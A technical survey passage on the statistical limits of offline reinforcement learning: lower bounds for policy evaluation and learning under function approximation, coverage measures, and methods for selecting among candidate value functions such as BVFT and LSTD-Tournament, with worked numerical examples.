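In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) assume that the Q-function of every policy is linear in $d$ known features. They also assume the best possible feature coverage, meaning that the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_\mu$ is $1/d$, the maximum when feature vectors have length at most 1. These conditions guarantee accurate predictions everywhere in ordinary linear regression, but any method needs on the order of $(d/2)^H$ records to evaluate a policy over $H$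 steps.

Their environment has $H$ levels, each with $d/2$ ordinary states and one special state. The data contain only the ordinary states, but the target policy starts in a special state and visits only special states. With $d = 8$, each level has four ordinary states, and the special state's feature vector is half the sum of theirs. If each ordinary state on a level has value $v$, linearity gives the special state the value $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 4v = 2v$. Ordinary states one level earlier can lead to this special state, so they are also worth $2v$, and the special state on their level is worth $4v$. The value doubles with each earlier level, so it doubles 20 times over 20 levels.

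Only the last-level rewards in the data provide any information. Each is +1 or −1, and their average is either 0 or $2^{-20}$ (about one in a million). The target policy's return is 0 if the average is 0, and 1 if it is $2^{-20}$. Telling the two averages apart takes on the order of $4^{20}$ records, or about a trillion.

In this environment, no estimator can avoid the kind of round-to-round error growth that FQE showed in the control-task experiments described earlier. Regression backwards from the last level is unbiased, but its variance is exponential in $H$. Wang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the squared error of this regression. Let $C_h$ be the largest ratio, over all directions, of the average squared size of the next-step features to that of the recorded features at step $h$. The bound grows with the product of these ratios. Over 20 steps, a ratio of 1.1 per step multiplies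 the bound by about 7, and a ratio of 2 by about a million.

With discounting and no final step, even unlimited data may not be enough. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this result to Amortila, Jiang and Xie (2020), who need only two states and also assume feature coverage. For example, suppose the first state leads to the second without a reward, and the second repeats forever, with the same unknown reward at every step. The only feature is $\gamma$ in the first state and 1 in the second, so with a parameter $\theta$ the states have values $\gamma\theta$ and $\theta$. If the data contain only the first state, the Bellman equation is $\gamma\theta = 0 + \gamma\theta$, which is true for every $\theta$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the average squared feature is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, yet the return from the first state could be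 anything from 0 to 99 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

In both cases, a better dataset would solve the problem, because the environments are small enough to record every state. Zanette proves a lower bound that holds even when the method's designer can choose any set of state-action pairs in advance and is given the exact reward and transition probabilities at each one. Evaluation still requires about $(1/(1-\gamma))^d$ pairs in the worst case. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $d = 11$ features, that is more than a billion pairs.

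The difficulty is that the Bellman equation subtracts one feature vector from another. A record with features $\phi$ and next features $\phi'$ gives the equation $(\phi - \gamma\phi')^\top\theta = r$, which constrains $\theta$ only along the direction $\phi - \gamma\phi'$. For example, if $\phi = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $\gamma\phi' = (0.6, 0)$, the difference is $(0, 0.8)$ and the record does not constrain the first parameter. Feature vectors have length at most 1, so such a cancellation is possible unless $\phi$ has a component larger than $\gamma$ in the affected direction. Only vectors in a small cap of the unit ball satisfy that condition, and the designer does not know in advance which of the exponentially many caps matters.

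Zanette's result depends on the infinite horizon. With a fixed number of steps and the same exact information, $dH$ well-chosen pairs would be enough, because one could solve for the values backwards from the last step. The result also leaves Chen and Jiang's conjecture open. Foster and colleagues point out that no data distribution gives Zanette's family of environments a bounded concentrability coefficient for all policies, so the difficulty could still be due to poor coverage.

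### Evaluation when the concentrability coefficient is 16

Foster and colleagues settled the conjecture with an environment in which the data's coverage coefficient is at most 16 for every policy. They state their main theorem for policy learning and extend it to evaluation.

The target policy moves from the starting state to one of many intermediate states, chosen at random from a subset that the analyst does not know. No policy can reach the other intermediate states. A reachable state leads either to final state X, which earns 1 at every step, or to final state Y, which earns 0. An unreachable state leads either to Y or to a third final state, Z, whose reward makes reachable and unreachable states equally valuable.

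The true environment belongs to one of two families. With $\gamma = 0.9$, they compare as follows:

| | First family | Second family |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are reachable | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Probability that a reachable state leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Probability that an unreachable state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Intermediate records that lead to X | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Intermediate records that lead to Y | 1/2 | 1/2 |
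| Intermediate records that lead to Z | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Reward per step in Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Target policy's return | 2.03 | 4.05 |

Half the records start in an intermediate state, with reachable and unreachable states equally likely to appear. The rest start in the starting state or in a final state other than Z. The data therefore include transitions into Z but never the reward there. Both families have the same recorded rewards and the same overall frequencies of X, Y and Z.

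An analyst could still tell the families apart by tracing a path. If a record shows the target policy's action leading to an intermediate state, that state is reachable, and another record might show where it leads. But this requires two records that share an intermediate state, which is unlikely when there are many states. Foster and colleagues prove that any method needs at least on the order of $S^{1/3}$ records, where $S$ is the number of states. If the states were black-and-white images of ten by ten pixels, there would be $2^{100}$ of them. The bound implies that with 500 million records, no method could then identify the family with more than 75% probability on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

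There are only two candidate functions, one for each family, and the right one is the true Q-function of every policy. The concentrability coefficient is 16 at every step. At the second step, for example, a policy may be in any of at least $S_1/4$ reachable states, where $S_1$ is the number of intermediate states. The policy's probability of being in a particular one is at most $4/S_1$. The data give each intermediate state a probability of $1/(2S_1)$, divided equally between two actions, so the ratio is at most

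$$\frac{4/S_1}{1/(4S_1)} = 16.$$

The state Z does not count against coverage because no policy can reach it.

Records that are irrelevant to the target policy cause the difficulty. If the data contained only reachable states, a modest number of records would be enough to work out the answer from the frequency of X. Foster and colleagues call this problem over-coverage. It qualifies the earlier finding that adding irrelevant data does no harm, which relied on Bellman completeness.

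Completeness fails here because a Bellman update depends on which states are reachable. In an environment from the second family, applying the Bellman operator to the first family's Q-function gives reachable intermediate states three times the value of unreachable ones. A complete class would need a separate function for every possible set of reachable states, so the logarithm of its size would be proportional to the number of states. The error bound contains that logarithm, so the bound would no longer guarantee efficient evaluation.

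The construction also requires randomness. In a deterministic environment, the squared temporal-difference error contains no variance from the next state, so it can identify the true Q-function, and coverage and realizability are then enough.

### Coverage in a compressed model

When there are so many states that none appears twice in the data, a method can tell them apart only through the candidate functions. If every candidate gives two states the same values, the method must treat them as one. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2024) shows that evaluation depends on coverage in the compressed model that this grouping creates.

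The compressed model's transition probabilities are averages over the states in a group, weighted by the data. For a deterministic target policy, the probability of moving from group $k$ to group $k'$ is

$$\bar{P}(k' \mid k) = \frac{\sum_{s \in k} \mu(s,\pi(s))\, P(k' \mid s, \pi(s))}{\sum_{s \in k} \mu(s,\pi(s))}.$$

Aggregated concentrability compares how often the target policy would visit each group under these probabilities with how often the data contain that group and the policy's action. It excludes sets of groups that the policy would visit too rarely to affect the estimate.

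In Foster and colleagues' environment, both candidates give all intermediate states the same value, so those states form one group. In the compressed model, the target policy therefore reaches Z with probability 3/8. No records in the data start in Z, so aggregated concentrability is infinite, even though the ordinary concentrability coefficient is 16.

Jia and colleagues also show that the gap can be exponential when a single behaviour policy collects all the data. Their example has three states at each of $H$ steps. The target policy's action leads from state 1 to state 2, from state 2 to state 3, and from state 3 to state 3 again. From the third step on, the target policy is always in state 3, and so are at least half the data.

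The candidates do not distinguish states 1 and 2, so these form a group. The behaviour policy takes the target policy's action only once in $H^2$ steps. Its usual action stays in the current state half the time and otherwise moves to state 3, so most of the group's records come from state 1. From there, the target policy's action leads to state 2, which is in the same group. The compressed model therefore predicts that the target policy will probably stay in the group for another step, and this error recurs at every step. With 20 steps, the model predicts that about a tenth of the target policy's trajectories are still in the group at step 19. In the data, the share of records from the group falls by about half at every step.

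Working through the example gives these coefficients:

| Steps | Concentrability in the true environment | Aggregated concentrability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14,000 | 20 million |
| 40 | 119,000 | 70 trillion |

The first coefficient grows roughly as $H^3$ and the second roughly as $2^H$.

To turn a gap like this into a lower bound, Jia and colleagues replace each state with many observations that look different but behave in the same way. There are again only two candidate functions. Estimating the return to within $\varepsilon$ takes at least on the order of $\bar{C}/\varepsilon$ records, up to logarithmic factors, where $\bar{C}$ is the aggregated concentrability. In the other direction, they adapt BVFT, a method that compares candidates in pairs, and show that it needs at most on the order of

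$$\frac{\bar{C}\, H^6 \log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^4}$$

records. Aggregated concentrability therefore determines the worst-case difficulty, but the two bounds leave a large gap in how the number of records depends on accuracy. Grouping can also improve coverage. If all states at each step belong to one group and the data always contain the target policy's action, $\bar{C}$ is 1, whatever the original coefficient was.

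### Whole trajectories do not remove the difficulty

All these results assume that the analyst sees separate transitions, but real datasets often contain whole trajectories. With whole trajectories, the analyst could easily trace a path through the environment of Foster and colleagues, who asked whether such data would make the problem tractable. Jia and colleagues found that, in the worst case, trajectory data do not make evaluation tractable.

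Their original example becomes easy with trajectories, because two consecutive transitions reveal the return. They therefore insert many copies of each step. In each copy, the target policy's action leaves the state unchanged, and the other action replaces it with a state drawn from the data distribution for that step. The behaviour policy takes each action with equal probability.

With 20 such copies, only about one trajectory in a million passes through all of them without a replacement. In the other trajectories, the state after the copies is independent of the state before them, so a trajectory provides little more information than separate transitions. The target policy never triggers a replacement, so its return does not change. The concentrability coefficient at most doubles. The number of trajectories needed for evaluation in the modified environments still grows exponentially with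 the number of steps in the original example.

This rules out a general guarantee for trajectory data, but such data could still help in particular environments. Patients' histories, for example, may contain patterns that the inserted copies would destroy.

### LSTDQ: evaluation without completeness

LSTDQ is a standard method for linear classes that relies on realizability but not completeness. Suppose $Q^\pi(s,a) = \phi^\top\theta$, and let $\phi'$ be the features of the next state and the action that the target policy takes there. The Bellman equation then says that $\phi^\top\theta$ equals the expected value of $r + \gamma\phi'^\top\theta$ at every pair. Multiplying both sides by $\phi$ and averaging over the data gives

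$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\phi(\phi - \gamma\phi')^\top\right]}_{A}\,\theta = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\mu[\phi\, r]}_{b}.$$

LSTDQ replaces $A$ and $b$ with averages over the records and solves for $\theta$.

Regressing the reward on $\phi - \gamma\phi'$ adds a variance term to the squared loss, as in the squared temporal-difference error, because $\phi'$ depends on which next state happened to follow. Multiplying by $\phi$ avoids this problem because $\phi$ does not depend on the next state. Statisticians call a variable used this way an instrument.

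The two-state example in which FQE diverged shows both a strength and a weakness of LSTDQ. The features are 1 and 2, the first state leads to the second, the second leads to itself, and the correct parameter is 0. If a fraction $p$ of the records come from the first state and $\gamma = 0.9$, then $A = 0.4 - 1.2p$ and $b = 0$. At $p = 0.5$, FQE diverges, but LSTDQ solves $-0.2\,\theta = 0$ and correctly finds $\theta = 0$. At $p = 1/3$, $A$ is zero and every $\theta$ solves the equation, so LSTDQ cannot identify the correct parameter. This happens even though the largest density ratio is only 1.35 and a method with a separate entry for each state would still work.

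LSTDQ therefore needs a measure of coverage that takes the features into account. An obvious candidate is $1/\sigma_{\min}(A)$, where $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the smallest singular value of $A$, since it becomes infinite when the system has no unique solution. Amortila and colleagues give several reasons why it is unsatisfactory:

- It depends on the units of the features. Multiplying every feature by 10 does not change the set of available functions, but it multiplies $A$ by 100 and makes the coverage look 100 times better.
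- It does not depend on where trajectories start, although the return does.
- Outside the case where the target policy collected the data, no known characterization explains when it is small.
- It does not reduce to aggregated concentrability when the features represent groups of states, or to the usual linear coefficient under Bellman completeness.

### Feature-dynamics coverage

Amortila and colleagues replace $1/\sigma_{\min}(A)$ with feature-dynamics coverage:

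$$C_\phi = (1-\gamma)^2\, \phi_0^\top A^{-1}\,\Sigma_\mu\, A^{-\top}\phi_0,$$

where $\phi_0$ is the average feature vector at the start of the target policy's trajectories. Rescaling the features does not change $C_\phi$, because the scale of $\phi_0$ changes too. With probability at least $1-\delta$ and enough records,

$$|\hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_\phi \log(1/\delta)}{n}} + \text{a term that shrinks faster than } \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

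The main term does not depend on the number of features, $d$, because estimating the return requires accuracy only in the direction $\phi_0$. The remaining term and the minimum number of records may still depend on $\sigma_{\min}(A)$. A second version of the bound removes this dependence by using matrices estimated from the data, but it adds $d$ to $\log(1/\delta)$. An analyst who knows $\phi_0$ can compute this version's coverage term directly from the dataset.

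For the two-state example, with trajectories that start in the first state, the measures are:

| Records from the first state | Largest density ratio | FQE's multiplier per round | $C_\phi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (target policy's own data) | 1 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| 0.3 | 1.29 | 0.99 | 19 |
| 1/3 | 1.35 | 1 | infinite |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.08 | 0.63 |

The density ratio gives no warning of the failure at one third, but $C_\phi$ does.

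To interpret the formula, let $B$ be the matrix that best predicts the next features from the current ones by linear regression on the data. It is the transpose of the matrix $L$ that governs FQE's errors. Since $A^\top = (I - \gamma B)\Sigma_\mu$, substitution gives

$$C_\phi = \bar\phi_B^\top\, \Sigma_\mu^{-1}\, \bar\phi_B, \qquad \bar\phi_B = (1-\gamma)(I - \gamma B)^{-1}\phi_0.$$

If the repeated predictions do not grow too fast, $\bar\phi_B$ equals $(1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t B^t \phi_0$, the discounted average of the features predicted by starting from $\phi_0$ and applying $B$ at every step. It has the same form as $C_{\mathrm{lin}}$, but uses the predicted features instead of the true ones.

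Earlier coverage measures are special cases:

- With a separate feature for each state-action pair, $B$ contains the true transition probabilities and $\bar\phi_B$ is the target policy's occupancy. $C_\phi$ is then the second moment of the density ratio. For the clinic it equals 2.375, if we leave out the pair that neither the data nor the policy contains.
- With a feature for each combination of group and action, $B$ contains the compressed model's transition probabilities. If the target policy treats all states in a group alike, $C_\phi$ is the second-moment version of aggregated concentrability.
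- Under Bellman completeness, $B$ predicts the expected next features exactly at every pair. Predicted and true features then have the same discounted average, so $C_\phi = C_{\mathrm{lin}}$.

These cases show why data that cover the target policy in the true environment are enough under completeness but not under realizability alone. Without completeness, errors spread according to the predicted dynamics, which may lead to feature directions that the target policy never visits.

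### Learning an optimal policy when the data cover every policy

Policy learning has its own lower bounds. In the main theorem of Foster and colleagues, the learner chooses between the action that leads to the intermediate states and a safe action with a known return. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the safe action returns 3.04 and the other returns 2.03 or 4.05, depending on the family. The wrong choice lowers the return by about 1 in either case, and any method needs at least on the order of $S^{1/3}$ records to choose reliably. A learner that could interact with the environment would only have to try the uncertain action repeatedly and average the returns.

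One might object that no policy could have collected these data, since half the intermediate states or more are unreachable. Foster and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem for data from a mixture of policies at particular steps. They arrange the intermediate states in layers, so that a policy can reach Z, but with a probability that halves with each layer. A dataset of realistic size then almost never shows the reward in Z. Any learner needs at least on the order of

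$$\min\left\{\frac{S^{1/3}}{(\log S)^2},\; 2^{C/32},\; 2^{1/(1-\gamma)}\right\}$$

records, where $C$ bounds the concentrability coefficient of every policy. Jia and colleagues object that these data come only from the first two steps of a trajectory. Their own result covers later steps and whole trajectories, but only for evaluation. They left the corresponding question for policy learning open.

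Zanette's lower bound for policy learning is also exponential in the number of features, but the same problem is easy for a learner that can use earlier observations to choose later ones. The rewards that matter lie in one small cap of the feature space, and transitions elsewhere show where it is. With exact rewards and transition probabilities, such a learner can find the cap and check it by trying $d+1$ policies for one step each. A learner with a fixed dataset cannot collect new observations from the cap after finding it.

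### Learning an optimal policy when the data cover only that policy

For evaluation, coverage of the target policy and completeness together solve the problem. For learning, coverage of the optimal policy and completeness do not. This is the result of Liu, Snyder and Wei (February 2026), whose example with four candidate functions appeared earlier. Reaching an average loss of at most $\varepsilon$ takes at least on the order of

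$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\min\left\{\sqrt{S},\; \frac{1}{\Delta^2}\right\}$$

records, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in value between the best and second-best actions. With a trillion states and $\Delta = 0.001$, both terms in the minimum are a million. Whole trajectories do not remove this difficulty either. The minimum then includes a third term, $2^H$, and the bound is smaller by a factor polynomial in $H$.

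In simpler problems, confusing two actions whose values differ by $\Delta$ causes an error of only $\Delta$. Here the error is constant however small $\Delta$ is, so the required number of records can become arbitrarily large even for a fixed $\varepsilon$.

Liu, Snyder and Wei split the loss into estimation error and decision complexity. Estimation error measures how far the remaining candidates are from satisfying the Bellman equation on the optimal policy's path. Decision complexity measures how much the learner can lose because those candidates lead to different policies. In their lower bound, completeness and coverage keep estimation error small, but decision complexity remains large.

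How the learner chooses among the remaining candidates also matters. Suppose there is one decision between actions $x$ and $y$, and the data leave two possibilities:

| Candidate | Value of $x$ | Value of $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.51 |

A common form of pessimism picks the candidate whose best value is lowest, here the second, and takes the action it values most, $y$. If the first candidate is correct, this loses 1. Choosing the action with the best worst-case value selects $x$ instead, which loses at most 0.02. Liu, Snyder and Wei extend this idea to problems with many decisions, where it is harder to apply because a candidate for the optimal Q-function does not give the values of other policies.

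Any one of three conditions limits decision complexity: the best action is better than every other by a clear margin, the objective penalizes departures from a reference policy, or, with continuous actions, the value falls off steeply enough around the best action. Either Bellman completeness or a second function class that contains the optimal policy's density ratio is enough to limit estimation error. Estimation error is also limited if Bellman errors have a simple linear structure and each sample contains two independent records from the same randomly drawn policy.

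Any condition on decisions can be combined with any condition on estimation. For example, with completeness and a suitable penalty for leaving the reference policy, the required number of records is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ now measures loss in the penalized objective. The same approach gives Conservative Q-Learning, a popular method that lowers its value estimates for actions the data do not support, its first guarantee beyond small tables of values.

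## How do methods choose among candidate value functions, and what coverage does each need?

A selection method needs a score that is lowest for the true Q-function and that we can estimate from held-out records. The squared Bellman error is lowest for the true Q-function, but we can't estimate it from those records when transitions are random. We can estimate the squared temporal-difference (TD) error, but with random transitions it may not be lowest for the true Q-function. Selection methods differ mainly in how they deal with this problem, and each needs its own form of coverage.

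### The double-sampling problem

As the clinic example showed earlier, the expected squared TD error of a candidate $Q$ is its squared Bellman error plus a variance:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma Q(s',\pi))^2\right] = \mathbb{E}_\mu\left[(Q - \mathcal{T}^\pi Q)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\mathrm{Var}(r + \gamma Q(s',\pi) \mid s,a)\right].$$

Jiang and Xie compare this variance with label noise in supervised learning, which adds the same amount to every predictor's squared error and so doesn't change the ranking. In value-function selection, the label includes the candidate's own value at the next state, so the amount of noise differs between candidates and can change their ranking.

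In the clinic example, consider candidates that value treating a sick patient at $x$, waiting at $0.8x$ and a recovered patient at 5. Each is the correct Q-function for some cure rate. The true rate of 0.75 gives $x = 3.75$, and a treatment that always worked would give $x = 4$. Only treated sick patients have non-zero TD errors, and their average square is $(0.8x - 3)^2 + 0.12\,(5-x)^2$:

| Value of treating, $x$ | Squared Bellman error | Variance | Squared TD error |
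|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.040 | 0.270 | 0.310 |
| 3.75 (true) | 0 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 3.95 | 0.026 | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| 4 | 0.040 | 0.120 | 0.160 |

Every value between 3.75 and 4.14 scores better than the true one. Overestimates have less variance here, so the bias improves their scores. With 50 treated patients, a value of 4 scores better than 3.75 whenever at least 28 of them recover, which happens in 99.9% of datasets.

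The double-sampling problem is named after the remedy mentioned earlier, which is to sample two independent next states from the same state and action. The noise in the resulting TD errors is independent, so their product averages to the squared Bellman error. Logged data rarely contain such pairs, so selection methods either estimate the Bellman update $\mathcal{T}^\pi Q$ by regression and square its difference from $Q$, or average TD errors without squaring them.

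### Estimating Bellman errors by regression

*Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* (Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues, 2023) proposes Supervised Bellman Validation (SBV). SBV randomly assigns 80% of the trajectories to a training set and the rest to a validation set. After the candidates are trained, it fits another regression for each one on the training set to predict the reward plus the candidate's discounted value at the next state. The candidate's score is the average squared difference between its values and the regression's predictions on the validation set.

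The extra regression has fixed targets, so its error on held-out records is a valid guide for tuning it. In the clinic example, suppose the regression has a separate entry for each pair and, for simplicity, is fitted and scored on the same 50 treated patients. The method then selects 4 over 3.75 only if at least 44 of them recover, which happens in 2% of datasets.

SBV selects policies. Its candidates estimate the optimal Q-function, its regression targets use the best next action instead of the target policy's, and the chosen policy takes the action with the highest value. The guarantee assumes that every state-action pair has a probability of at least $\psi$ in the data. If the estimated root mean square Bellman error is at most $\varepsilon$, and that estimate is off by at most $\eta$, then

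$$\text{error of } Q \le \frac{\varepsilon + \eta}{\sqrt{\psi}\,(1-\gamma)}, \qquad \text{loss in return} \le \frac{2(\varepsilon + \eta)}{\psi\,(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where the error of $Q$ is also a root mean square over the data. With 1,000 equally common pairs, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon + \eta = 0.01$, the limits are 3.2 and 2,000. If rewards are at most 1, no return can exceed 10, so the second limit is useless. Zitovsky and colleagues conclude that Bellman errors relate more closely to the accuracy of a Q-function than to the performance of its policy. Their analysis of SBV itself covers only unlimited data.

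The clinic's records fail this coverage condition because they contain no treated recovered patients. Zitovsky and colleagues discuss a slightly weaker condition. Evaluating one fixed policy requires much less coverage. If the regression uses the target policy's next action, the earlier error bound applies, and the data need to cover only that policy.

Identifiable Bellman Error Selection (IBES), from Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues, changes what the regression predicts. It fits a function $h$ to the TD error $\delta = r + \gamma Q(s') - Q(s,a)$, where $Q(s')$ is the value of the best next action, and scores the candidate by the average of $2h\delta - h^2$. If $b$ is the expected TD error at each pair, this score averages to

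$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[b^2] - \mathbb{E}_\mu[(b-h)^2],$$

which is the squared Bellman error minus the regression's own squared error. Suppose $b$ is 0.2 and the regression is off by 0.05. The IBES score is 0.0375 instead of 0.04, whereas the SBV score could be 0.0225 or 0.0625. Bellman errors may also be easier to predict than Bellman updates. For a good candidate they are close to zero everywhere, so even a small network can represent them. IBES fits networks of several sizes and keeps the one with the lowest validation error.

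For a problem with $H$ steps, the loss from choosing a policy this way is at most

$$2H\sqrt{C\,(\varepsilon_{\text{sub}} + \varepsilon_{\text{est}})}.$$

Here $C$ is the largest density ratio at any step for any candidate policy or for an optimal policy. The optimal policy is included because the loss depends on Bellman errors along both its path and the chosen policy's path. The term $\varepsilon_{\text{est}}$ is the error in choosing the candidate with the smallest Bellman error, and it shrinks with more data. More data does not reduce $\varepsilon_{\text{sub}}$, the smallest average squared Bellman error of any candidate. With $H = 20$, $C = 5$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{sub}} = 0.001$, the limit is at least 2.8 for any number of records.

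Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues give an example in which choosing by Bellman error fails. One candidate is 100 times the optimal Q-function, and another is the optimal Q-function plus random noise. The first has a huge Bellman error but ranks the actions perfectly, so its policy is optimal. IBES would choose the second because its Bellman error is smaller. Unlike IBES, choosing policies by their FQE estimates doesn't require a near-optimal candidate or data on an optimal policy, but FQE's settings are harder to tune.

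### BVFT: grouping pairs by what two candidates predict

Both regression methods need a function class that contains the Bellman updates or Bellman errors. Xie and Jiang (2021), in *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability*, avoid this requirement by building a class from the candidates. Their method, Batch Value-Function Tournament (BVFT), compares candidates in pairs. For a fixed target policy, it works as follows:

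1. Round the values of every candidate to a grid.
2. For each two candidates, divide the state-action pairs into groups on which both rounded candidates are constant.
3. Within each group, average $r + \gamma Q_i(s',\pi)$ over the records.
4. Compute the root mean square difference between $Q_i$ and these group averages. This is the loss of $Q_i$ against that opponent.
5. Choose the candidate whose worst loss against any opponent is smallest.

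Repeated regression can diverge in FQE, but not when the functions are constant within groups. The regression then only takes averages, and an average is never further from the truth than its worst input, so each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. If one of the two candidates is $Q^\pi$, then $Q^\pi$ is constant within the groups, apart from rounding, and is the only function that the regression leaves unchanged.

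Comparisons between two wrong candidates can give arbitrary results, but they don't harm the selection. The true Q-function has almost no loss in any comparison, and every wrong candidate is also compared with the true one.

The number of groups is at most $(V_{\max}/\varepsilon_{\text{grid}})^2$, where $\varepsilon_{\text{grid}}$ is the rounding error. It does not depend on the number of states, which is why BVFT can handle very large problems. For choosing a policy whose loss is at most $\varepsilon V_{\max}$, with one candidate equal to the optimal Q-function, the sufficient number of records is on the order of

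$$\frac{C^2 \log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^4 (1-\gamma)^8},$$

up to further logarithmic factors. One factor of $1/\varepsilon^2$ is the usual statistical cost, and the other comes from the number of groups. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as many records, instead of four times.

The coefficient $C$, the product of $C_{\mathcal{A}}$ and $C_{\mathcal{S}}$, is stricter than the concentrability coefficient. In the data, every action must have probability at least $1/C_{\mathcal{A}}$ in every state. For every state, the probability of starting there and the probability of reaching it in one step from any state-action pair must each be at most $C_{\mathcal{S}}$ times the state's frequency in the data. The clinic fails the first requirement because it never treats recovered patients. If its doctors treated one patient in ten in each state, $C$ would be $10 \times 2 = 20$, compared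 with a largest density ratio of 5 for the target policy. With $\gamma = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the theory would require a grid fine enough to allow 320 million groups, and more than a trillion records.

BVFT needs such strict coverage because its errors spread according to transition probabilities averaged within groups of state-action pairs, not the true ones. The one-step condition survives this averaging because if no state-action pair leads to a given state with probability above a certain limit, no average over pairs does either. Ordinary concentrability is not guaranteed to survive it. Xie and Jiang construct a simple environment in which every policy has a bounded concentrability coefficient but BVFT still fails, because certain states have no data. Foster and colleagues later proved a lower bound, with two candidates and a coefficient of 16, which shows that no other selector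 could succeed in general under this weaker condition. The one-step condition is not always necessary, though, since BVFT also works in a natural case where the target policy collects its own data. For evaluating one policy, aggregated concentrability measures the coverage that BVFT needs.

Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, made the method practical by trying several grids and automatically keeping the one with the lowest BVFT loss. If the grid is so fine that every record has its own group, each group average is a single target and the loss equals the root of the average squared TD error, which is too high because of double-sampling bias. A coarser grid averages out more noise, but if it is too coarse, rounding errors raise the loss again. With few records, there may be no grid that is both fine enough to separate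 the candidates and coarse enough to average out the noise.

### LSTD-Tournament: two candidates as features

LSTD-Tournament, from Liu, Zhao and colleagues, keeps the pairwise comparison but replaces the groups with LSTDQ, which needs features in which the true Q-function is linear. The two candidates themselves can serve as features:

$$\phi(s,a) = \begin{pmatrix} Q_i(s,a) \\ Q_j(s,a) \end{pmatrix}.$$

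If $Q_i$ is the true Q-function, the correct parameter vector is $(1, 0)$, and if $Q_j$ is, it is $(0, 1)$. The selector does not need to solve the LSTDQ equations $A\theta = b$. It only checks how badly each of these two vectors violates them. Substituting $(1, 0)$ leaves two averages, one for each feature:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[Q_k(s,a)\,(Q_i(s,a) - r - \gamma Q_i(s',\pi))\right], \qquad k \in \{i, j\}.$$

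For a longer list, the score of $Q_i$ is the largest absolute value of this average over all candidates $Q_k$, and the selector chooses the candidate with the lowest score. Like LSTDQ, the method avoids the double-sampling problem because it multiplies the TD error by a function of the current state-action pair instead of squaring the error.

If the true Q-function $Q_{i^\star}$ is one of $m$ candidates, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the selected candidate's estimate of the return is off by at most

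$$\max_{i \ne i^\star} \frac{24\, V_{\max}^3}{\sigma_{\min}(A_{i,i^\star})} \sqrt{\frac{\log(8m/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The number of records needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ therefore grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, instead of $1/\varepsilon^4$ as in BVFT. Coverage affects this number through $\sigma_{\min}(A_{i,i^\star})$, the smallest singular value of the $2 \times 2$ matrix for a wrong candidate $i$ and the true one $i^\star$, while matrices for two wrong candidates have no effect.

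A small singular value can mean that the data are poor, but it can also mean that the two candidates are nearly the same. The clinic example shows the difference. Let the true Q-function compete with the Q-function for a different cure rate, and let half the records always come from recovered patients. If treated sick patients make up a fraction $p$ of the records, and the rival's value of treating is $3.75 + \Delta$, then

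$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 2.5 + 3p\Delta \\ 2.5 & 2.5 + 3p\Delta + 0.8p\Delta^2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \det A = 2p\Delta^2.$$

The determinant approaches zero if either $p$ or $\Delta$ does:

| Treated sick patients in the data | Rival's cure rate | Rival's error in the return | $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 3.75 | 0.30 |
| 5% | 0.52 | 0.375 | 0.0028 |
| 5% | 0.72 | 0.0375 | 0.000028 |
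| 0.05% | 0 | 3.75 | 0.0028 |
| none | 0 | 3.75 | 0 |

The value 0.0028 appears twice, for very different situations, and the theorem gives the same limit in both. When the rival's cure rate is 0.52 and the data contain 50 treated patients, LSTD-Tournament chooses the rival in only 1.4% of datasets, and the mistake results in a loss of 0.375. When the rival's cure rate is 0 and only 0.05% of the records are useful, 61% of datasets with 1,000 records contain no treated patient. The two candidates then have the same score, and a wrong choice results in a loss of 3.75.

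The limit is also very loose. Even with 5% useful records and a rival cure rate of 0, the formula requires more than two billion records to guarantee an error below 0.5 with 95% probability. In practice, 1,000 records are almost always enough to identify the right candidate. The theorem is more useful for showing what the method depends on than for planning how many records to collect.

Near-identical candidates are common because teams often compare networks that differ only in learning rate or training length. In their main experiments, Liu, Zhao and colleagues use one candidate and the difference between the two as features, each divided by its standard deviation. This keeps a small difference from making the matrix nearly singular, but their theorem does not cover the rescaled features.

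### Selecting among simulators

Sometimes the candidates are simulators instead of Q-functions. Each simulator $M_i$ implies a Q-function $Q_i$ for the target policy, so any of the methods above can choose among them. But simulators provide extra information that can replace the assumptions about function classes.

Comparing each simulator's predicted next state with the recorded one can favor a wrong simulator, which is a version of the double-sampling problem. Suppose the next state is $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability. A correct simulator draws its own random next state, which differs from the recorded one half the time, so the average squared distance is 2. A wrong simulator that always predicts 0 has an average squared distance of only 1. Scoring simulators by the probability they assign to the recorded state would avoid this bias, but most complex simulators produce samples, not probabilities.

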